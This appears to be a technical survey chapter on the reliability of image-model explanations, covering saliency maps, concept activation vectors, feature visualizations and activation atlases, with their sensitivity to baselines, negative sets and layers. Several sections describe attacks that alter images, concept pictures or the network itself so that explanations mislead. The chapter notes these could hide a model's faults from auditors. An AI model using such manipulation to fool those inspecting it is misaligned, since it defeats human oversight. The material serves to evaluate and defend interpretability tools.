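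The maps closely matched their targets for all six methods, and no classification changed. Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation's map barely changed when they altered a photograph to fool the classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues designed their alterations to change the map instead of the label, and the map changed as they intended.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Grad-CAM among the methods that these two studies manipulated, but neither tested it. More recent attacks on saliency maps and integrated gradients include *eXIAA* (2025).

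### Curvature and smoothing

A gradient map can change quickly where the network's output curves sharply. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of the output's second derivatives, measures this curvature. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient is the same for every image. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the next simplest case, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is then

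$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\; g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

$w \cdot \delta$ is largest when every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and it then equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ equal weights, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10 for 100 inputs but about 388 for the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large $w \cdot \delta$.

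This case explains how the gradient can change a lot, but not how importance moves from one object to another. Every pixel's gradient changes by the same proportion, so the map looks the same after rescaling. Importance moves only when a network combines several units whose gradients change differently. In such networks, the steps that change the map most can also differ in direction from the steps that change the label. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 small photographs and concluded that they can be at right angles. This helps explain how a map can change while the label stays the same.

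A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its gradient changes only at the bends between them, and $H$ gives a search no guidance. Both teams therefore ran their searches on a copy of the network that used softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and then tested the altered images on the original network:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend and a small $\beta$ a gentle one. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that $\beta$ limits how far an attacker can change the map of a softplus network. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and $d(p,q)$ is the distance between images $p$ and $q$ along the surface, then

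$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

where $C$ depends on the weights, and the gradient must not come too close to zero nearby. Two images that look alike can still be far apart along a strongly curved surface, in which case the limit allows a large change.

The proof suggests a defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The original network classifies the image, but the map is computed from a copy with softplus activations and a small $\beta$. In the two-pixel network that computes the larger of its inputs, swapping the values 0.51 and 0.50 moved all the importance from one pixel to the other. With softplus and $\beta = 10$, the same swap changes the gradient only from about (0.52, 0.47) to (0.48, 0.52).

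In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original map from the manipulated images for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but these attacks were much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a single ReLU unit, β-smoothing is equivalent to averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but needs only one backward pass.

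However, a smoothed map describes the smoothed network, which can behave differently from the original. With $\beta = 1$, the two-pixel network's gradient at (0.51, 0.50) becomes about (0.50, 0.12). The map is very stable, but it gives the first pixel about four times as much importance as the second, although the original network treats the two pixels alike. The safe amount of smoothing depends on the size of the numbers inside the network, so an analyst should check that the smoothed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original.

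### Is the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the saliency methods for these changes, since the gradient is correct at both images. If they are right, networks that react less to small changes in the input should have better maps.

In adversarial training, a program alters the training images at each step to increase the network's error as much as it can, within a limit on how much the images may change, and the network learns from the altered images. Its gradient maps usually look cleaner than those of an ordinarily trained network, with recognizable parts of the object instead of scattered dots.

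Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation. They define a network's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image with a different label. For a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$, this distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

The same formula measures how well the gradient, $w$, lines up with the image. For the image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a robustness of 3. Weights of (3, 4) give 5, the highest possible value, and make the gradient map a copy of the image. The researchers trained several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different penalties on large gradients. The more robust versions had maps that lined up better with the images. The relationship is exact only for linear models, and on handwritten digits it levelled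 off.

This is weak evidence that the explanations are better, since guided backpropagation produces maps that resemble the image even when the network's weights are random. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have small gradients that matched clean-looking saliency maps, and these networks became harder to fool with adversarial examples. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the training may have transferred some of that network's robustness as well as the appearance of its maps.

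The benefit also depends on the saliency method. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five network designs. It tested whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object, and how well a box computed from the map matched the person's. Adversarial training improved the results for the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, but made no significant difference for Grad-CAM and its predecessor, or for methods that remove parts of the image. Like the earlier box test of Grad-CAM, these tests rely on the assumption that the network uses the object. Adversarial training also reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs from 76% to 56%.

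*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a further drawback of adversarial training. It concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random noise added to the image, but it worsened a score that compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). For gradient maps of clothing pictures, the score rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and adding a layer that blurs the network's early activations brought it down to 11.8. On CIFAR-10 photographs the blurring hardly helped. The score was 2.33 with ordinary training, 2.55 with adversarial training and 2.54 with the blur added.

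This score divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can get worse even when the map becomes more stable. If a map changes by 10 units while the logits change by 2, the ratio is 5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 8 and 1, the ratio rises to 8. The score is useful for finding maps that change while the output barely does, but a higher value doesn't mean that a user would see less stable maps. The tests also used random noise, so the results don't show how much a deliberate attack would change the maps.

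The objection is therefore partly right. Training changes how noisy and unstable gradient maps are, so some of the instability comes from the network. But smoothing also stabilizes the maps of a network whose weights stay the same, so the choice of method matters too. Stability also doesn't make a map correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still mark a misleading region. If a network identifies gulls by the water behind them, one method could produce a stable map of the water and another an equally stable map of the gull.

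### Changing the pictures that define a concept

An attacker can also manipulate a concept activation vector (CAV) by altering the small set of pictures it depends on, which analysts may reuse many times. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered only the concept pictures, leaving the network and the images under study unchanged. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The alterations moved the activations of striped pictures towards the average for unrelated pictures, so the resulting CAV no longer pointed towards stripes.

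For stripes and zebras, the researchers measured the average size of the sensitivities instead of the usual TCAV score, and repeated each measurement with 70 negative sets. The table gives the results for four layers of InceptionV1 when the attack targeted the layer the analyst was examining.

| Layer | Original pictures | Random noise added | Deliberately altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
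| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Brown and Kvinge conclude from the random noise results that concept methods are brittle even without an attacker. In this table, though, noise had a large effect in only one layer, and only deliberate changes caused large drops in every layer. The noise results are still a reason to repeat an analysis in several layers and with pictures of different quality.

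The researchers also made an irrelevant concept seem important. After they moved pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, "corgi" appeared to matter for the class "honeycomb". The attacker doesn't need access to the analyst's network, because pictures altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the stripe scores in another convolutional network and in most of the tested layers of a vision transformer. A 2025 attack uses the negative examples instead.

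The same altered pictures spoiled a form of feature visualization that uses a CAV to steer the image towards a concept. On a standard measure of visual difference between sets of images, two runs with clean concept pictures differed by 0.26, while runs with clean pictures differed from runs with altered ones by more than 1.3.

### Changing the network to change its visualizations

Feature visualization starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs, so a network could behave one way on photographs and another during visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of network that do this.

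Researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1, the network that Carter and colleagues used for their atlases. The circuit distinguishes photographs from the images generated during visualization with 99.5% accuracy. A unit with this circuit might respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a doughnut. The researchers could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they falsified the visualizations of every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

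Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, and their other method exploits this difference. They added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive for every training photograph but dominate during visualization. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods require someone to alter the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the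 last third.

They conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. The result supports a narrower claim, that an honest analyst cannot assume the network handles visualizations and photographs in the same way. Some low similarity is expected, because early layers respond to colours and textures, in which a visualization naturally differs from a photograph, and a rank correlation over a whole layer includes many units that have little to do with cats. But similarity was also low in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, where a good visualization should resemble a photograph.

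Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a perfect visualization could reveal. Suppose an analyst knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Two units with two inputs between 0 and 1 might compute

$$f_1 = 0.99x_1 + 0.01x_2, \qquad f_2 = 0.01x_1 + 0.99x_2$$

Both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization can guarantee a better prediction than guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about saliency maps, it concerns the worst case. It also assumes that the analyst sees only the two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form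 hypotheses, testing these by other means, and also looking at real photographs.

Photographs are an incomplete safeguard, because an attacker can also change which ones activate a channel most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) did this by retraining AlexNet, an older image classifier. They made goldfish appear in the top photographs for many channels in a layer, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic visualizations stayed largely the same, and one still suggested cats when most of the channel's top photographs showed goldfish.

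The altered channels really did respond most strongly to those photographs, so the explanation was not quite false. When the researchers pushed the original top photographs down the rankings in the fifth layer, the average rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.53, which means the channels' behaviour had changed considerably. The explanation can still mislead, because a handful of top photographs may be a poor guide to how a channel responds to all the others.

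Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, replaced the synthetic pictures without adding any units, so inspecting the network's design would not reveal the change. They retrained the network to respond differently to the intermediate images produced while generating a visualization, while keeping its activations on photographs close to their original values. In ResNet-50, the visualization for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In tests on smaller networks, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy and the widest lost 2 to 5, so the manipulation is easier to hide in larger networks.

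Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking the photographs that activate the unit most as a defence. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack, and they still mostly showed spiders. But Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, manipulated the top photographs and the synthetic pictures together, so agreement between the two does not prove that they are right. Several of these researchers also note that such techniques could hide a model's biases or faults from an auditor.

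### What this means for activation atlases

Every picture in an activation atlas is a feature visualization, so the same weakness could affect a whole atlas. None of these experiments attacked an atlas, and Brown and Kvinge list atlases among the methods that still need testing. An atlas shows averages over many units, so an attacker would have to change the pictures for many directions in activation space at once. This seems possible, because the silent units in ResNet-50 changed the picture of every unit in a layer.

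The layout and class labels of an atlas would be harder to falsify this way, because they come from the activations and gradients of real photographs. An attack that preserves the network's behaviour on photographs should leave the layout mostly intact. A cell whose picture shows a penguin but whose label is "fire engine" would look suspicious, although such a mismatch can also occur without an attack when a cell averages unrelated activations.

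An analyst can check for both problems by looking at the photograph patches whose activations went into an atlas cell. If the picture shows fur but the patches show water, the picture is unreliable, whatever the cause. A test like Carter and colleagues' baseball patches is a stronger check, because a false picture could suggest a wrong hypothesis but could not change the network's answers.

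## Measurements of how results depend on the analyst's choices

Even without an attacker, an explanation of the same network and image can change with the analyst's choice of example pictures, layer, baseline or grid size. Repeating the analysis shows only part of this effect, because each repeat varies some choices and keeps the rest fixed.

### The negative set

A concept activation vector (CAV) computed from a random sample of pictures is itself random. Schnoor and colleagues derived its average and its spread. For a PatternCAV, which is the difference between the average activations of the concept set $P$ and the negative set $N$, these are

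$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_P - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_P}{|P|} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{|N|}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for each kind of picture. Adding pictures shrinks the spread but leaves the average where it is, and the average depends on the negative pictures as much as on the concept pictures.

Suppose the concept pictures have a mean activation of (1, 1). On average, the CAV is (1, 0) if the negative pictures have a mean of (0, 1), and (0, 1) if they have a mean of (1, 0). For an image whose logit gradient is (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1 with the first negative set and −1 with the second. If every image in the class has this gradient, switching from the first set to the second lowers the TCAV score from 1 to 0, even though the concept pictures are the same.

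The analyst has to try a different kind of negative picture to find this problem, because repeating the analysis with the same kind would not reveal it. If each unit's activation has a variance of 1 and each set has 50 pictures, the sensitivity has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Across hundreds of fresh batches, the sensitivity would nearly always be positive with one kind of negative picture and negative with the other. Either result would pass the usual significance test, and using 5,000 pictures per set would only make both look more certain.

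Schnoor and colleagues also designed an attack to illustrate the worst case, using a ResNet-18 network that classifies small photographs. The attacker chooses a sign for each of three classes, and an optimization changes the CAV to push each class's sensitivities away from its chosen sign. Their histograms show the sensitivities shifting, but they report no success rates. The attack operates on activations, so it doesn't show that someone could find real photographs with the same effect.

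A medical example shows how hard it can be to choose a suitable negative set. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognize melanoma and computed CAVs for clinical concepts, such as regular or irregular blood vessels in a skin lesion. With random skin images as the negative set, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But then CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV.

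CAVs for contrasting concepts can be similar because they share a negative set. Suppose the mean activations are (0, 0) for images without vessels, (2, 1) for images with regular vessels and (2, −1) for images with irregular ones. If the images without vessels are the negative set for both concepts, the CAVs are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. If each kind of vessel is instead the negative set for the other, the CAVs are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions.

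Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores weren't meaningful with either negative set, because one set gave inaccurate classifiers and the other gave vectors that didn't represent their labels. These problems weren't visible in the scores, which were much the same with both negative sets and consistent across layers for many of the concepts. Irregular features also raised the malignant logit, as a doctor would expect.

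### The concept pictures

CAVs also depend on the pictures used to define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene, computing CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two labelled photograph collections, ADE20K and Pascal. The classifiers ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

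Low similarity between CAVs does not show how many TCAV scores would change. Some of it may be ordinary sampling variation, which an analyst could measure by comparing CAVs from two halves of one collection. Two other concept methods showed the effect of the choice of dataset more directly. One explains a class by a weighted sum of the concepts labelled in each picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but by plaything and road with Pascal. The other method labels single units, and 60 of the 123 it labelled got very different labels with the two datasets. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

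Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the collections' different contents. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend using pictures similar to the network's training data, though few collections have the necessary labels.

They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A network that can't reliably detect a concept, such as a bathtub, is unlikely to use it to recognize a class, such as a bathroom. The median normalized average precision, a score from 0% to 100% adjusted for how rare each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

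The comparison favours the classes, because the network was trained to recognize scenes, while a linear model predicted the concepts from the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. Activations from a scene network gave similar results, but that network wasn't trained on the concepts either. A network might also use a cue too vague to count as a concept, such as a large white shiny surface, without distinguishing a bathtub from a toilet. A low score therefore casts doubt on an explanation but doesn't disprove it.

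The number of concepts in an explanation is another choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in pictures. A program then used their answers to work out which of four classes the explanation favoured. For every picture, correct answers would have led to the network's own prediction.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Correct class | Median time per picture |
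|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Longer lists of concepts took participants more time and did not improve their accuracy. Even eight concepts were barely better than showing people pictures that the network had assigned to each class. Of the participants, 82% preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Most were not specialists, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

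### Layers, related concepts and position

An analyst who has settled on the pictures must still choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs in two layers consistent if they have the same effect on the network. If $f$ computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations $a$, this means that for every input

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Even a single ReLU unit breaks this rule. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed $v_2$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved that perfect consistency requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in two neighbouring layers were more consistent than random vectors, but even vectors optimized for consistency were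 not perfectly consistent.

The definition is so strict that failing to meet it means little in practice. How often TCAV scores in different layers disagree about whether a concept raises or lowers a logit matters more. Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement as $|2q - 1|$, where $q$ is the share of layers in which the score is above the level for random CAVs. The measure is 1 when all layers agree, 0.5 when three out of four do, and 0 when they split evenly.

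They computed this for ResNet-50 and for networks trained on Elements, an artificial dataset they designed for such tests. Each Elements image contains several simple shapes whose colour, texture, size and position the researchers control. Agreement averaged 0.868 for ResNet-50 and 0.841 for Elements, so about 93% and 92% of layers agreed with the majority. But 14% of the ResNet-50 values and 23% of the Elements values were 0.5 or lower. Two consecutive layers of one Elements network both encoded shapes with over 93% accuracy, yet "cross" appeared to raise the logit for "solid red squares" in the first and lower it in the second, a conflict that repeated tests of one layer would not have revealed.

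Different layers may represent different aspects of a concept, so scores from two layers can differ and each be correct for its own layer. The analyst can't report either score as the whole network's sensitivity to the concept.

Related concepts cause a different problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. A CAV is entangled with another concept if its dot product with the activations is always higher for images that contain that concept than for images that don't. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity when colours and shapes were independent. They were slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost the same when red shapes and triangles always coincided. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

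In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class defined by texture and shape alone. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They argue that the network probably didn't use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But a network could count red as evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake on this dataset, so the score might be right. Testing the network on a red striped square, which the dataset never contains, would help to show whether it uses colour.

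A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the pictures. In a convolutional network, an analyst can arrange the CAV's numbers by position and compute the vector's length at each position. When Nicolson and colleagues used pictures with stripes only on the left, the lengths on the right were close to zero, so that side contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score. This can be useful, as with the class "striped triangles on the left", for which CAVs for stripes on the left scored high and those for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random ones. But an analyst who collected pictures with the concept on one side would get a CAV for that side without knowing it.

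Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting these lengths. In the melanoma network, the plot for dark image borders was bright mainly at the top. Randomly flipping the concept pictures hardly changed the plot but made the classifiers more accurate.

### The formula for the direction

Even with the pictures and the layer fixed, the result depends on how the analyst computes the direction. In experiments by Pahde and colleagues, PatternCAVs followed a concept's true effect more closely than classifier CAVs did. With a classifier CAV, noise can push the TCAV score to 1 or 0 even when the concept has no effect on the logit. Suppose a concept adds 1 to each of two units, and the logit is the first unit minus the second, so the two changes cancel. If the noise has a variance of 1 in the first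 unit and 4 in the second, the best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy unit, and its direction is (1, 0.25). The sensitivity is then 0.75 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. If the two variances are exchanged, the sensitivity is −0.75 and the score is 0. The difference of means is (1, 1) in both cases and correctly gives a sensitivity of 0.

More pictures would not help, since the classifier would only converge more closely on the same direction. Classifier CAVs also depend on the strength of the penalty on large weights, the scale of the activations and, when there are few pictures, the random seed. Rerunning the program unchanged would reveal only the effect of the seed.

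Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to correct networks that had learned to rely on timestamps in skin images. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, then measured how much of the relevance in its saliency maps was on the timestamp. For VGG-16, the share fell from 62% to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of classifier CAV, and to 26% with PatternCAVs. For two other network designs, no CAV lowered it by more than three percentage points, so a better CAV direction doesn't guarantee a successful correction.

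Classifier CAVs are still better for detecting whether a picture contains a concept. Elisha and colleagues chose the difference of means for ConEx, but their comparison with other methods changed both the formula and the way they prepared the pictures, so it doesn't isolate the formula's effect. Using the difference of means also doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of negative set.

### The baseline of a saliency map

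Integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline, much as a CAV depends on the choice of negative set. Suppose a network adds two pixels, $x_1 + x_2$, and an image has the values (1, 1). With the baseline (0.5, 0), the attributions are (0.5, 1). With (0, 0.5), they are (1, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 1.5, as completeness requires, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders. Checking completeness therefore doesn't reveal the dependence on the baseline, and neither does rerunning the method, which involves no randomness and gives the same map each time for a given baseline.

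*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs for integrated gradients and two variants that follow a different path from the baseline to the image. It scored each map by adding and removing the pixels that the map ranks highest, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy of the image |
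|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients and changed the ranking of the methods. The spectral version was best with a black baseline, and the guided version was best with an average-colour baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients outperformed the guided version when the baseline was a blurred copy of the image.

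Each baseline has its own weakness. With a black baseline, the path starts with images unlike any in the training data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that training did not constrain the gradients there. An average image can also be highly atypical. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) shows with small artificial examples that a baseline far from the input can distort the attributions, because the path picks up gradients from unrelated parts of the decision boundary.

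Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports less noisy maps from averaging over random-noise baselines, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes expected gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the data, as more stable in practice. In the two-pixel example, averaging gives (0.75, 0.75), which removes the conflict. But the analyst still has to choose which baselines to average, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) stresses that each way of choosing a baseline carries its own assumptions.

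The effect is sometimes small. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations to measure how much a concept contributes to a class. Replacing the baseline of zeros with average activations or random noise largely preserved the ranking of images by concept attribution. A single number per image is coarser than a map of pixels, so it can change in fewer ways.

An openly stated baseline can be an advantage because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, it makes the question explicit. For example, if a radiologist wants to know how a scan differs from a healthy one, a healthy scan is the right baseline. The baseline becomes a problem when software supplies a black image and the reader doesn't know that this was the comparison.

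### Methods that disagree

The result also depends on the choice of saliency method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the numerical scores of different methods were not comparable.

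Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations, and sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign. If one explanation of a loan decision ranks the top three features as income, age and debt, and another ranks them as income, debt and age, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

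One study compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP. On a network that predicts the risk scores of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups agreed little with each other. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline.

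Feature agreement looked better than the other measures on this network because the data have only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the measure couldn't fall below 0.6, and two random sets would average 0.71.

For images, agreement between methods depended on whether the features were superpixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Two maps can easily rank single pixels differently even when they mark the same object, so the 0.001 figure probably exaggerates the difference a viewer would see.

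In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the defendant network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their main reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%). Choosing the explanation that matches intuition favors plausibility and would hide cases in which a network has learned something unexpected.

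Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve disagreements. Of the 14 participants behind that figure, all of whom had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules, five had no solution and two used some measure of faithfulness. The group is too small to support a precise percentage for the profession.

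Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are accurate either. Gradient times input and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation agree in ReLU networks because they are nearly the same calculation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree about them, with an amount of disagreement that the developer can set. This may make explanations easier to use, but the methods can still share a mistake.

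### The sample, layout and grid of an atlas

An activation atlas depends on the photographs that supply its activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recommends using the kind of data the analyst wants to understand, and enough of it to cover what the layer represents. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000 and fills 5% of the positions in that photograph, an atlas that takes one random position from each photograph would include about 50 examples of it in a sample of a million, but only about 5 in a sample of 100,000. Drawing a new sample from the same collection would show whether such a rare region is stable, but would not reveal concepts missing from the collection.

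An activation atlas's grid can hide a concept that the sample contains. If a cell holds 90 vectors for fur, (1, 0), and 10 for water, (0, 1), its average is (0.9, 0.1), and its picture will show almost entirely fur. A finer grid might give the water its own cell. Carter and colleagues compare the grid size to the bar width in a histogram, and in some of their atlases the grid becomes finer as the viewer zooms in. Changing the cell size can reveal concepts hidden by averaging, which rebuilding the atlas on the same grid can't do.

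The layout also changes with the projection algorithm, UMAP or t-SNE, and with its settings. Carter and colleagues don't measure by how much, but a flat chart must distort some distances whichever algorithm is used. If 512 activation vectors each have a single active unit, a different one in each vector but always at the same strength, then every pair of vectors is equally far apart. On a flat page, only three points can all be the same distance apart. If the closest two of the 512 points are 1 centimetre apart on the page, some other pair must be at least 20 centimetres apart.

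Real activations are less extreme, and UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours rather than all distances. Rerunning it with new random seeds and settings can show which groups stay together and which gaps appear only in some runs. But every run projects the same high-dimensional space onto two dimensions, so a distortion can recur each time and be mistaken for a finding. To claim that two cells are close, an analyst has to measure the distances between the original activation vectors.

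## Experiments on models whose reasons are known

Repeating an analysis can show that a result is unstable, but a stable result can still be wrong. To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need to know already what the network relies on. They train a network on images with a planted signal, such as a caption that names the class, and confirm from its predictions that it relies on the signal. They then see whether an explanation reveals this.

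Confirming the reliance is hard because a signal can be enough to produce an answer without being the only thing the network uses. Suppose a network recognizes a gull from either the bird or the water, just as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ reaches 1 when either input is large enough. It would label a picture of empty water "gull", so it uses the water. But it would also recognize a gull on a plain grey background, so a map that marked the bird in an ordinary photograph would not be wrong.

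### Captions that name the class

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart, using photographs with a caption at the bottom. For one network, the captions always named the right class. For the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced some or all of the captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that had learned from the photographs should do about as well as before, and one that had learned from the captions should do much worse.

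The researchers used this accuracy as an approximate truth for judging TCAV scores. For each class, they computed one CAV from photographs and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. All four networks recognized cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for cab photographs was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for photographs rose with it.

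Saliency maps conveyed much less. Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to make maps for the networks trained on the most and least reliable captions, then showed them to 50 online workers. For each class and method, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed which was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

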